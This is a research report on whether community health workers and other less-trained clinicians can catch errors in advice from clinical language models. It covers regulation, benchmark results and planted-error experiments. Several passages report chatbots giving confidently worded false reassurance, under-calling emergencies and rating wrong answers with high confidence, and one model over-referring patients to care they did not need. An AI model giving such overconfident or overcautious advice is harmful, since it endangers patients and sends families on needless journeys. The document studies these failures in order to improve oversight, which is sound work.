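# Whether less-trained health workers can catch errors made by clinical language models

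## The health workers, the tools and the assumption that someone can check

Large language models (LLMs) are systems trained on text that write answers in ordinary language, and some health programmes now use them to advise on patient care. The usual argument for their safety is that they only give advice, which a health worker reads before anything happens to a patient. In much of the world, that health worker is not a doctor. She may be a village volunteer with a few weeks of training, or a clinician with a three-year diploma and no senior colleague on site. It is uncertain how often these workers notice that the advice is wrong.

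In an invented but ordinary example, a community health worker in rural Rajasthan, in north-western India, visits a woman who is eight months pregnant. The woman's face and hands have swollen, and she has had a severe headache since the morning. The worker sends a voice message in Hindi to a medical chatbot on WhatsApp. Within seconds it replies that swelling is common late in pregnancy, that headaches often come from heat or too little water, and that the woman should rest and mention both at her next check-up. The reply is well written but wrong, because a severe headache with a swollen face in late pregnancy is a danger sign, a finding that calls for urgent referral whatever the suspected diagnosis. It can point to pre-eclampsia, a disorder of high blood pressure that can kill mother and child. No doctor is present, so whether the woman reaches a hospital that day depends on whether the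 worker recognises the danger sign and acts on it.

### The workers and their training

India calls this worker an ASHA, short for Accredited Social Health Activist, and has nearly a million of them. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a chatbot for these workers, describes them as volunteers who get three to four weeks of initial training and earn incentives for each task. An ASHA serves about 1,000 people. She visits pregnant women, helps with check-ups and deliveries, monitors newborns and gives advice on vaccination, family planning and anaemia. Her supervisor, an auxiliary nurse-midwife, has 18 months of training and oversees ASHAs in several villages, so a call or a visit can be hard to arrange, and the supervisor may not know the answer either.

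Nigeria's community health extension workers (CHEWs) have a similar name but a very different job. A CHEW holds a three-year licensed diploma and is often the main provider in a rural clinic, examining patients, diagnosing them and choosing their treatment. Kenya's clinical officers also complete a three-year diploma and see patients independently.

Nurses are harder to place because their training varies widely in length and their duties range from carrying out a doctor's orders to running a clinic alone. Junior doctors have finished medical school, usually after five years or more, and work under a senior doctor who may be available only by phone. They have far more schooling than an ASHA or a CHEW, but they also meet patients unlike any they have seen before. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians’ interactions with AI* (Hunton, The and Ilgen, 2026) describes a hypothetical doctor in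 the second year of specialist training in emergency medicine, whose young patient has had weeks of recurring fever, a rash that comes back and pains that move from joint to joint. The doctor has no experience with similar cases and may ask an AI tool for the possible causes, the tests and the first steps of treatment.

Length of training only roughly predicts which advice a health worker can check. A clinical officer who has treated childhood malaria for ten years may judge advice about a feverish child better than a doctor in her first month on the ward. Evidence about one cadre is therefore weak evidence about another.

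### How the advice arrives

A model can reach these workers as a chatbot, as a second opinion or as an alert.

With a chatbot, the worker starts the exchange. She types or speaks a question, sees a complete answer, and decides whether to follow it, ask again or call someone. The model has only the information she gives it. If the ASHA in Rajasthan had left out the headache, no model could have considered it. Hunton and colleagues list several features that make such answers hard to judge. The same question can produce different answers on different tries, and the wording tends to be confident even when the model's internal certainty is low. The exchange is also private, so no colleague is there to question the answer. Some chatbots have human support, but people don't always review every answer. ASHABot sends nurse-midwives only the questions it cannot answer from its document library, so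 its own answers reach the ASHA before any human has read them.

When a tool gives a second opinion, the worker first examines the patient, writes down her findings and plan, and submits the note. The model returns comments, perhaps suggesting a missing test or a different drug, and she decides whether to change what she wrote. Ramjee and colleagues mention an earlier tool of this type for Nigerian community health workers, which relied solely on notes from the visit and took no further questions. A later clinic trial in Kano, Nigeria, also tested a second opinion. The worker can compare the model's judgement with the one she recorded, whereas a chatbot user may never have formed one. However, the comments may lead her to drop a correct plan, and if she overlooked a danger sign, the model cannot supply it because it is not in the note.

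An alert, by contrast, appears without the worker asking for it. The software runs in the background while she fills in the patient's record, and it shows a warning only when the model flags an entry as a likely mistake. A clinic trial in Nairobi, Kenya, tested this kind of tool. When a warning appears, the worker decides whether to change the entry or dismiss the warning. When none appears, she has nothing to decide, and she may take the empty screen as approval of a plan whose mistake the model missed. Hunton and colleagues suspect that clinicians think less critically about recommendations that appear unrequested in a record system than about answers they had to frame a question for, but they give no data on this.

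### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

To catch an error, a health worker must notice that the model's advice is wrong and not act on it. A worker who doubts a dose but gives it anyway has not caught the error. Researchers have to count both over-reliance (following wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice), because a worker who always ignored the model would never over-rely on it but would get no benefit from it.

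Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it, is one cause of over-reliance. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices in the United States, describes two kinds of error that result. Users make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission when they fail to act because nothing prompted them. For example, a health worker might follow a chatbot's wrong answer, or fail to act because an alert didn't appear. The FDA adds that the bias grows in urgent situations, when the user has too little time to consider other information.

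Health workers can also miss an error because they don't know the right answer, which is easy to confuse with automation bias. Suppose a screen shows ten times the right dose of paracetamol for a small child. A doctor who knows the dose but accepts the figure shows automation bias, because she has discounted her own knowledge. An ASHA who never learned the dose has no such knowledge to discount, though the child gets the same overdose. A reminder to be sceptical of computers might help the doctor, but it wouldn't help the ASHA tell which figures to doubt.

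### Where the rules assume a qualified reviewer

In the United States, whether the FDA regulates decision-support software as a medical device can depend on whether a health professional can check it. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, such software is not a device if it meets four conditions. The FDA explained how it interprets them in non-binding guidance on 29 January 2026, which replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or practice guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement. The last condition, Criterion 4, rests on the assumption that the professional can check the software's recommendations. The software must let her independently review the basis for them, so that she does not rely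 primarily on them.

The FDA requires this professional to be licensed, registered or certified to give health care by a state, territory or other governing body. Its examples include physicians, licensed practical nurses and technologists, but it does not name community health workers. If US law applied to them, a CHEW's licence would probably satisfy the wording, but an ASHA's few weeks of training might not. The difference would matter a great deal, because the FDA treats software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device.

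The FDA's worked examples do mention training. In one, software lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease, and its user "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to understand the practice guidelines behind the list. In others, the user must be able to assess clinical studies, and a tool for choosing depression treatments fails Criterion 4 partly because its users cannot get the full study reports. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and validated the software, at a level that suits the intended user, and notes that some developers may need to run usability tests. It sets no test of whether that user would recognize a wrong recommendation.

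The FDA drops this assumption when time is short. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet Criterion 4, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review its output. An alarm for stroke or sepsis is therefore a device, whereas a notice about a drug interaction need not be. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still has not settled when a decision counts as time-critical. This gap is awkward for a chatbot that takes any question, because an urgent message can look routine, as the one from Rajasthan does to anyone who does not recognise the danger sign in it.

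The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies and institutions, with strict rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical ones. Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's edition, the provider must supply such a system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. That awareness helps the doctor in the paracetamol example but does little for the ASHA. *Article 26*, in the same edition, is more relevant to her problem. It requires the deployer, which could be a hospital or a health service, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them support.

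Whereas the FDA mostly accepts a credential, the EU text requires competence, but it does not specify how much. Neither article names a medical profession or a length of training, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for oversight. An employer could appoint one of its own nurses or care assistants as the overseer if it judged her competent.

None of this applies yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*, an online copy of the Act with its current timetable, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under Annex I. The National Law Review lists medical devices among the products already subject to EU safety legislation, so the later date is the relevant one for most diagnostic and treatment software. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026,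 set both dates.

The same law softened a related duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were literate in AI. Under the new wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they must take measures to support that literacy but need not guarantee any specific level of it in any individual. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a strict duty would not suit every organisation and would burden smaller enterprises in particular. The amendment also allows the European Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 for certain products where other EU safety law protects people at least as well. That range includes Article 14 but not the requirement for competent overseers, which is in Article 26.

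The World Health Organization (WHO) has a wider audience than the American and European texts, neither of which was written for a clinic in Kano or a home visit in Rajasthan. It has issued guidance on large multimodal models, which can handle material such as images as well as text. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, summarise the guidance's emphasis as risk management throughout a system's life, transparency, and the involvement of qualified professionals in deployment and use. Their summary does not specify a cadre or length of training for "qualified". A health ministry could take the word to mean qualified for the post, which would include every ASHA who has completed her training, or qualified to judge the particular answer, which might exclude ASHAs for most questions about drugs. The research literature tends to focus on licensed professionals.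 In their own review of 140 studies, Strong and colleagues define clinicians as licensed health care professionals involved in decisions about patients.

Hunton and colleagues doubt the assumption even for clinicians. They argue that clinicians are likely to turn to AI for complex or ill-defined problems, where they should trust their own judgement least. They add that decades of research have shown people to be unreliable at supervising automated systems over long periods. The argument is stronger for workers with less training, because someone with four weeks of it reaches the limits of her knowledge sooner and more often. It is not decisive, though, since recognising a wrong answer can take less knowledge than producing a right one. An ASHA who could not explain pre-eclampsia may still remember from her training that a pregnant woman with a bad headache and a swollen face has to go to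 hospital.

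## What a worker must know to notice a wrong dose, a missed danger sign or false reassurance

How much a health worker must know to reject a wrong answer depends on the error. For example, a ten-month-old girl has a fever and fast breathing, and has refused both the breast and water since the morning. Fever with fast breathing suggests pneumonia, and inability to drink is a danger sign in a child this young. The girl should go to hospital that day. Her community health worker asks a chatbot what to do. The reply may give a wrong dose, leave out the question of whether the girl can drink, or advise the worker to watch her at home.

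### One child, three faulty answers

Suppose the chatbot correctly recommends hospital, and adds that the worker can give 1,000 mg of paracetamol for the fever if the girl can swallow it. The dose card in the worker's bag lists 100 mg for a child of this age. Ten times that amount, repeated through the day, could damage the girl's liver. But the figure doesn't look strange, because 1,000 mg is a common adult dose. The worker might stop if she had to count out ten 100 mg tablets, but with 500 mg tablets she would need only two.

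A worker who knows the child's age or weight can find the error by reading the right row of the card, without knowing how paracetamol works. She can't find it by examining the girl. She can find it in the chatbot's text only if the text contradicts itself, for instance by giving a correct dose per kilogram next to the wrong total, and she does the multiplication. If the drug is not on the card, she has to know the usual dose or look it up. A clinical officer who prescribes the drug every week may sense at once that the figure is too high.

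An answer can also be dangerous without containing a false statement. Suppose the worker types only that the girl has a fever and is breathing fast. The chatbot replies that this may be pneumonia, names the right antibiotic at the right dose, and tells the worker to check on the girl in two days. That could be good advice for a girl who was drinking normally, but the chatbot never asked whether she was. The dose card would confirm the dose, so it would not reveal the omission. The worker can discover it only if she thinks of the question herself, from memory or from a printed list of danger signs. She can then answer it simply by offering the breast or a cup and watching whether the girl swallows.

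Now suppose she reports everything, including the child's refusal to drink. The chatbot replies that feverish children often lose their appetite, and suggests giving small sips and watching the child at home for a day or two. A worker who has learned the danger signs can reject this false reassurance without making a diagnosis, but she has to trust the danger sign on her card over the chatbot's well-argued reply.

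Other reassurances are harder to reject because they don't conflict with anything on a short list. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave invented cases to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service. One patient was a 36-year-old with asthma who had wheezed for 12 hours and used a rescue inhaler four times, with only partial relief. The researchers classed the case as an emergency. In one reply, ChatGPT Health noted that the patient was still talking in full sentences, "which is reassuring", and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The remark was true, but a reader had to understand the test results to see why it should not settle how urgent the case was. The results included a raised level of carbon dioxide in the blood. Together with low oxygen and weak breathing, that is a warning that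 the lungs may soon fail. An experienced doctor would probably know this and a junior doctor might, but an ASHA's training would not cover it.

### Why omissions and confident wording escape notice

A worker can check a stated dose, such as "1,000 mg", or any other false statement against a card, a colleague's opinion or her own memory. To notice an omission, she has to know what a complete answer would contain and check the reply against it item by item, because nothing on the screen shows her what is missing. A reply with eight sensible points may look complete just because it has so many.

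In one large test of AI medical advice, more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. The cases were based on questions that American generalist doctors had sent to specialists, and specialists and other board-certified physicians rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. Depending on the model, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. These rates may not apply to village workers, whose questions are usually simpler than those a doctor sends to a specialist.

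A model's wording can also make its errors hard to notice. A nurse-midwife who is unsure of an answer may hesitate on the phone, correct herself or say that she'll have to check, and the worker can take these as cues to ask someone else. A model's prose has few such cues, and its errors read as smoothly as its correct advice. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025), physicians sorted the faults in chatbot answers into five kinds, and poor writing was the rarest.

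Asking the model how sure it is may not help either. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), each chatbot rated its confidence alongside its advice. Of 1,665 ratings, 95.6% were high, including all 23 given when a chatbot understated the urgency of an emergency. Twenty-three cases is a small sample, but a reader who relied on the ratings would have had no reason to doubt any of those answers.

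### Which errors a machine could check

A dose can be checked against a stored limit with ordinary arithmetic, without a language model. A second model can also check simple facts about drugs. In *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026) gave 20 short medical statements, half of them false, to two models and three pharmacists. GPT-4o agreed with the pharmacists on all 20. OpenBioLLM-70B, an open medical model, disagreed with them on one, about giving an antihistamine to infants.

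The models did less well at checking advice. GPT-4o had answered a hypothetical 23-year-old who thought she might be pregnant and was taking isotretinoin, an acne drug that can harm a fetus. Early in the reply it told her to stop the drug after a positive pregnancy test, and at the end it told her to stop immediately. The pharmacists wanted her to stop without waiting for a test. When the researchers asked for any contradictions, the check missed this one, and GPT-4o rated all 13 claims it found in the answer as true. This was a single scenario with a 2024 model. The weakness may be more general, though, because checking the claims in a text can miss a lack of urgency or a question that should have been asked.

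The table lists what would reveal each error. We used workers' training and duties to infer which of them have the necessary knowledge, and did not measure it.

| Error | What reveals it | Who probably has that knowledge | Could a machine check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold dose of a drug on the worker's card | The card, with the child's age or weight | Any cadre that can use the card, including ASHAs | Yes, if the software has the drug, the dose and the child's age or weight |
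| Tenfold dose of a drug not on the card | The usual dose, from memory or a reference book | CHEWs, clinical officers, nurses and doctors who use the drug often | Yes, with a longer list of limits |
| No question about drinking | A list of danger signs, then offering the child a drink | Any cadre that has learned the list or carries it | Partly: a form can require an answer, but not an honest look at the child |
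| Advice to stay at home despite a listed danger sign | The list of danger signs | Any cadre that has learned the list or carries it | Yes, if the worker has recorded the sign |
| Advice to wait when the patient has no listed sign | Knowledge of how the illness develops | Experienced clinicians, who may still disagree | Poorly: a second model may repeat the misjudgement |

### How often models make such errors

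The closest match to a community health worker's questions comes from Rwanda. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions that 101 community health workers in four districts had recorded by voice in Kinyarwanda. Local general practitioners and senior nurses wrote answers, and the researchers generated others with Gemini-2-Flash, GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Meditron-70B, all of which predate mid-2025. Six senior doctors rated the answers to a random 524 questions on 11 scales from 1 to 5, including scales for omissions and for the likelihood and severity of harm. The researchers dropped 18 questions because the raters could not resolve their disagreements, leaving 506.

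Gemini-2-Flash averaged 4.49 and GPT-4o 4.48, and all five models outscored the local clinicians on every scale. On omissions, the general practitioners averaged 3.38 and the nurses 3.28. The raters seemed to prefer the models' longer, more structured answers to the clinicians' brief ones. For a worker who would otherwise wait for a busy nurse to call back, these scores are a real argument for the chatbot. But rare failures barely change an average, so a model could score 4.5 overall and still, in one reply out of fifty, tell a worker to keep a very sick child at home.

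Between September and December 2024, Draelos and colleagues put 222 one-line questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama (almost always version 3.1). About a third of the questions concerned babies and children. Physicians judged 21.6% of Claude's answers and 43.2% of Llama's problematic, with Gemini and GPT-4o in between. They judged 5.0% of Claude's answers and 13.5% of GPT-4o's unsafe. Several answers recommended giving babies water, which can kill a young infant. In a reply about heartburn, GPT-4o falsely reassured the user that certain kinds of pain were unlikely to come from the heart.

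GPT-4o therefore did very well in Rwanda and badly here. Part of the reason must be the method, since Rutunda and colleagues averaged scores, while Draelos and colleagues counted failures and had only one physician judge each answer. The questions also differed, because the Rwandan workers had learned to describe a patient's age, symptoms and history, while "What should I do if my child is constipated?" omits even the child's age. Advice to give water is harmless for a four-year-old but may not be for a newborn. The physicians' most frequent complaint was that the chatbot had not asked for such details.

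Under-called emergencies, in which a model recommends less urgent care than the patient needs, have drawn the most public attention. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health in January 2026, when it used a version of GPT-5-mini, and reported that it under-called 51.6% of emergencies. That figure rests on 64 answers about two illnesses. ChatGPT Health under-called the emergency in 28 of 32 answers about asthma and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. It made no such error in 128 answers about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery from the heart. It therefore under-called only illnesses that were still getting worse, not those with unmistakable signs. If that pattern holds for children, a chatbot told that a feverish baby cannot drink may well get it right, but it would be more likely to under-call her illness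 a few hours earlier, when she was drinking less than usual.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on six other models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It used the same two illnesses, each described with and without test results. With the original exam-style prompt, which required a single letter from A to D, the models rated 17% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. The rate was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's own words and let the models answer in prose, and 21% when they kept the patient's words but asked for a letter.

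Every prose answer scored as a miss advised the patient to see a doctor promptly, typically that same day, which the scorers counted as less urgent than going to the emergency department now. No prose answer told the patient to stay at home. A physician who audited a sample of the answers judged such advice safe in two of these cases and disagreed with the original study that the asthma case was an emergency. The 50% therefore partly reflects disagreement among experts about the right answer. An ASHA can't reasonably be expected to settle that disagreement, but the difference between "now" and "today" could still matter to her patient if the hospital is several hours away.

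*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on messages from patients, some of them incomplete. With a short instruction to be brief, safe and clear about what to do, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in 9.8% of the urgent cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 13.7%. HuatuoGPT-o1, an open model built for medicine, failed in 56.9%. There were only 51 urgent cases, so the gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 is two answers. But GPT-5.5 was often too cautious, recommending professional care in 56.9% of the cases where self-care or a further question would have been right. A community health worker who followed all that advice would send many families on unnecessary journeys.

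Rates for wrong doses are harder to find. A related measure is whether a model mentions contraindications, the reasons not to give a particular patient a particular treatment. *WHBench* (2026) tested 22 models on women's health, including Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's o3. Depending on the model, 88.7% to 100% of answers recognised urgency, but 18.4% to 94.3% mentioned contraindications. A programme that chose a model for its ability to spot emergencies could still get one that often fails to mention contraindications.

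Results for leading commercial models may also not apply to the model on a clinic's own computer, especially in a local language. In the Rwandan study, scores fell by only 0.15 points when the researchers prompted four of the models in Kinyarwanda, although Meditron-70B produced nothing usable. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), two fluent Hausa speakers scored 128 answers against Nigeria's treatment guidelines, giving 2 for a correct answer and -1 for an actively harmful one. Models small enough to run locally averaged 1.57 in English and -0.03 in Hausa. A leading commercial-grade model averaged 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa, with no harmful answers in either language. The sample was small, but model size seems to have mattered more than language.

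Additional training on local material doesn't reliably solve the problem. Ajibade and Odunsi (2026), in *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare*, tested two Nigerian chatbots that HelpMum built by further training Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on thousands of health questions and answers. The maternal-health version scored 4.9% better than the original model. The vaccination version scored 5.2% worse, and safety concerns rose by 400%, though a percentage rise that large can start from a handful of cases.

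### What the worker doesn't tell the model

A worker who does not know that drinking matters is unlikely to ask the mother about it, so she leaves it out of her message to the model. For the same reason, she does not notice when the answer omits it. Researchers in Kano studied this problem by giving their model a physician's notes.

A model could make up for missing facts by asking for them. Hua and colleagues included 74 messages that were too vague to act on, where the right response was a question. Without special instructions, the 11 models asked one in only 19.0% of their answers. The short safety instruction raised this to 33.5%. More often, they recommended a non-urgent visit to a clinician without asking first. With the instruction, average accuracy was 58.4% across all messages and 73.9% on the last message in each case, by which point the patient had disclosed everything. The mix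 of cases differed too, so missing facts may not explain the whole gap.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues are somewhat more favourable to the models. In their test, 60% of prose answers made the advice depend on something the patient still had to check or report, such as going to hospital if a blood sugar reading was high. An answer like this could save the girl with pneumonia, because "Refer her at once if she cannot drink" would tell the worker to look for a danger sign the worker had not mentioned. But a worker without a meter cannot use a blood sugar threshold. The models' prose answers were also right less often when the case included only symptoms and history (72.6%) than when it included test results or other measurements (84.7%). A community health worker will usually have only symptoms and history.

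Small differences in wording can also change the advice. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) describes a study by Andrew Bean of Oxford University and colleagues, in which members of the public consulted chatbots about invented medical situations. Two participants described the same life-threatening condition. One wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had" and got advice to go to the emergency room. The other did not use those words and got advice to take aspirin and stay at home. Overall, only 43% of participants chose the right next step. OpenAI replied that the researchers had used an older version of ChatGPT and that it had since addressed some of the concerns. Community health workers may well do better than these participants because they have more training, but a newer model would still depend on someone mentioning how bad the headache is.

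The Rwandan workers had help with this. Before recording anything, they attended a one-day workshop on describing a patient's symptoms, background and treatment so far, including details such as age and sex. Nurses then listened to all 7,143 recordings and rejected 1,534 of them, about a fifth, for giving too little information for a clinician to answer, being poorly structured or having bad audio. The nurses did not record which reason applied. The models' high scores are only for the questions that passed this screening. In everyday use no nurse would screen the messages, so the chatbot would also receive the incomplete ones.

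## Experiments with planted errors, from students to specialists

A health worker may know a danger sign and still follow advice that ignores it. To measure how often this happens, researchers give people cases with advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and record what each person decides. Most of the experiments that compare levels of training used medical images and took place in Europe or the United States, so the least-trained participants are usually students or junior doctors.

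### How to score a checker

Two simple measures track over-reliance and under-reliance: the share of wrong advice that people reject, and the share of right advice that they accept.

Neither share shows why a person went wrong. Suppose a clinical officer writes down her own diagnosis for each patient before she sees the model's, and the model is wrong about 20 patients. She had the right diagnosis for 12 of them and keeps it for nine. For the other eight, her own diagnosis was wrong too, and she goes along with the model. She has rejected nine of the 20 errors, or 45%, but she gave up a right diagnosis in only three of the 11 cases she missed.

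Relative self-reliance is a stricter measure that leaves those eight cases out. It counts only the cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, and measures how often she still ended with the right answer. The clinical officer did so in nine of 12 such cases, so her relative self-reliance is 75%. Relative AI reliance counts only the cases in which she was wrong at first and the model was right, and measures how often she ended with the right answer.

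These two measures help separate automation bias from missing knowledge. An officer who often abandons right answers is deferring too much, while one who often makes the same mistake as the model needs to learn more medicine. But both measures require a first answer, and a community health worker who asks a chatbot what to do may not have one.

Signal detection theory, the study of how people tell a signal from background noise, supplies another measure, called d′ ("d-prime"):

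d′ = z(share of wrong advice rejected) − z(share of right advice rejected)

Here z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A worker who rejects 40% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice has a d′ of −0.25 − (−1.28), or 1.03. If she rejected 40% of both, her d′ would be 0, because she would be just as likely to reject right advice as wrong advice. A more trusting colleague who rejects 20% of wrong advice and 3% of right advice has a d′ of 1.04. She can tell good advice from bad about as well as the first worker, but she needs stronger grounds to reject it.

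### What checking costs when most advice is right

If the worker who catches 40% of wrong advice and rejects 10% of right advice handles 1,000 consultations, and 5% of the advice is wrong, she will catch 20 of the 50 wrong recommendations and let 30 through. She will also reject 95 of the 950 right ones. The 5% is hypothetical, but it lies within the range of 2.9% to 24.6% that Wu and colleagues found for severely harmful advice.

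If she had followed every recommendation, all 50 errors would have reached patients, but she would have lost no good advice. Her checking prevented 20 errors but also rejected 95 good recommendations. It does more good than harm only if following a wrong recommendation is more than 4.75 times (95 ÷ 20) as harmful as losing a right one. A tenfold overdose would easily do that much more harm than losing a reminder to drink more water, but it is less likely to do that much more harm than losing a referral to hospital.

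In general, checking breaks even at a harm ratio of r(1 − p) ÷ cp, where p is the share of advice that is wrong, c the share of wrong advice caught and r the share of right advice rejected. The ratio rises steeply as errors become rarer.

| Error rate and worker, per 1,000 consultations | Errors stopped | Errors passed | Good advice lost | Harm ratio at which checking breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
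| 5% wrong; she rejects 40% of wrong and 10% of right advice | 20 | 30 | 95 | 4.75 |
| 1% wrong; same worker | 4 | 6 | 99 | 24.75 |
| 1% wrong; more trusting worker (20% and 3%) | 2 | 8 | about 30 | about 15 |
| 1% wrong; less attentive worker (20% and 10%) | 2 | 8 | 99 | 49.5 |

With better models, then, the same worker's checking may do more harm than good, even though she is no worse at it. The arithmetic counts every rejection as a complete loss, which overstates the harm if she looks up the dose or calls a nurse and ends up with the same treatment. It also counts all errors equally. A programme could get a much better ratio by telling workers to check only doses and danger signs, where errors do the most harm and workers can check the answer against a card.

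The last two rows show what might happen if people catch fewer errors when errors are rare. A worker who has seen 200 good answers in a row might reasonably become more trusting, and would then also reject fewer good answers. Or she might stop paying attention but still reject answers she dislikes. The experiments that compare levels of training can't show which is more realistic, because each used a single error rate.

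### Wrong readings of medical images

The largest differences by experience come from mammogram reading. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

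When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell in every group, to 19.8% among the least experienced, 24.8% among the moderately experienced and 45.5% among the most experienced. Some of this drop may reflect help from the right suggestions rather than harm from the wrong ones. The suggestions also came from the researchers rather than a real system, and Sánchez notes that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use. So although the results are good evidence that wrong advice can mislead specialists, they don't give a reliable estimate of how often this happens in a clinic.

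Missing advice can mislead them too. Sánchez also reports a 2026 study that tracked the eyes of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service as they read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The sample was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but the result somewhat supports the worry that users of an alert tool treat the absence of an alert as approval.

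Wrong advice from people can also mislead health workers. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, physicians received the same wrong advice attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. An ASHA who phoned a nurse-midwife and got a wrong answer might follow it as readily as one from a language model.

#### Ear infections, from students to senior doctors

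A larger Swedish experiment covered a wider range of training. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) tested 259 medical students and primary care doctors on 21 photographs of children's eardrums. For each photograph, they had 30 seconds to choose between a normal eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum and an acute infection. The distinction matters because doctors often give antibiotics for infections but should not give them for fluid alone. The participants then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities that supposedly came from an AI. One of the researchers had made up the probabilities so that the diagnosis rated most likely was right for 18 photographs and wrong for three.

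Accuracy rose from 67% to 83% when the advice was correct and fell from 41% to 25% when it was wrong, below the 33% expected from random guessing among three options. Students' accuracy fell to 17% with wrong advice.

On 322 occasions, someone first gave the right diagnosis and then received wrong advice. The final diagnosis was right on 148 of them, a relative self-reliance of 46%. Relative AI reliance was 51% (784 of 1,530 occasions). This figure is less certain because the counts behind it imply 78% accuracy with right advice, while the paper reports 83% elsewhere.

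Participants seem to have changed some diagnoses for reasons that had little to do with the AI. When a participant's first diagnosis and the advice were both right, the final diagnosis was still wrong 9% of the time. People seem to have been guessing at some photographs, probably more often at the three shown with wrong advice, which were harder from the start. A control group that saw the photographs twice without advice would have shown how much of the fall came from guessing.

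Hedman and colleagues write that the most experienced doctors were not misled by the wrong suggestions, but their own figures contradict this. When the advice was wrong, scores fell by 20 percentage points among doctors with 11 or more years of experience, from 56% to 36%, and by 18 points among students. The claim seems to rest on an index of automation bias, which was 0.9 for these doctors and 1.4 for the students. The overall index matches the number of right answers given up divided by the number kept, so 0.9 means that the senior doctors abandoned a right answer almost as often as they kept it. Their relative self-reliance was therefore about 53%, against about 42% for the students, so experience gave some protection, but much less than Hedman and colleagues suggest.

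#### Radiographers and an AI that was often wrong

Radiographers take X-rays and in some hospitals also interpret them. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, most of them in the UK or Ireland, decided whether X-rays of arms and hands showed an abnormality. Each received three of 21 examinations. They gave an opinion, saw a coloured map of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and then saw its verdict with a percentage for its confidence. The researchers did not have to plant errors, because they used a real AI that had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations. It gave one of its wrong verdicts with 99.3% confidence.

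Accuracy fell by 9.6 points among the students and 4.3 among the qualified radiographers when the verdict was wrong, and rose by 13.0 and 14.7 points respectively when it was right. These differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The students said significantly more often that the verdict had changed their minds (32.7% against 19.3%). The figures for wrong verdicts come from only 53 decisions by students and 39 by qualified radiographers, and many participants looked at the X-rays on a phone.

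Participants' trust in the AI, rated from 0 to 5 at the start and end of the experiment, fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among the students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among the qualified radiographers, after only three examinations each. If poor advice makes people more careful this quickly, they would have far less reason to be careful with a tool that is wrong once in a hundred cases, and experiments with many errors would overstate how many errors people catch in ordinary work. This is an inference from trust ratings, though, and the radiographers never worked with a more reliable AI for comparison.

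#### Trainees and the diagnosis of autism

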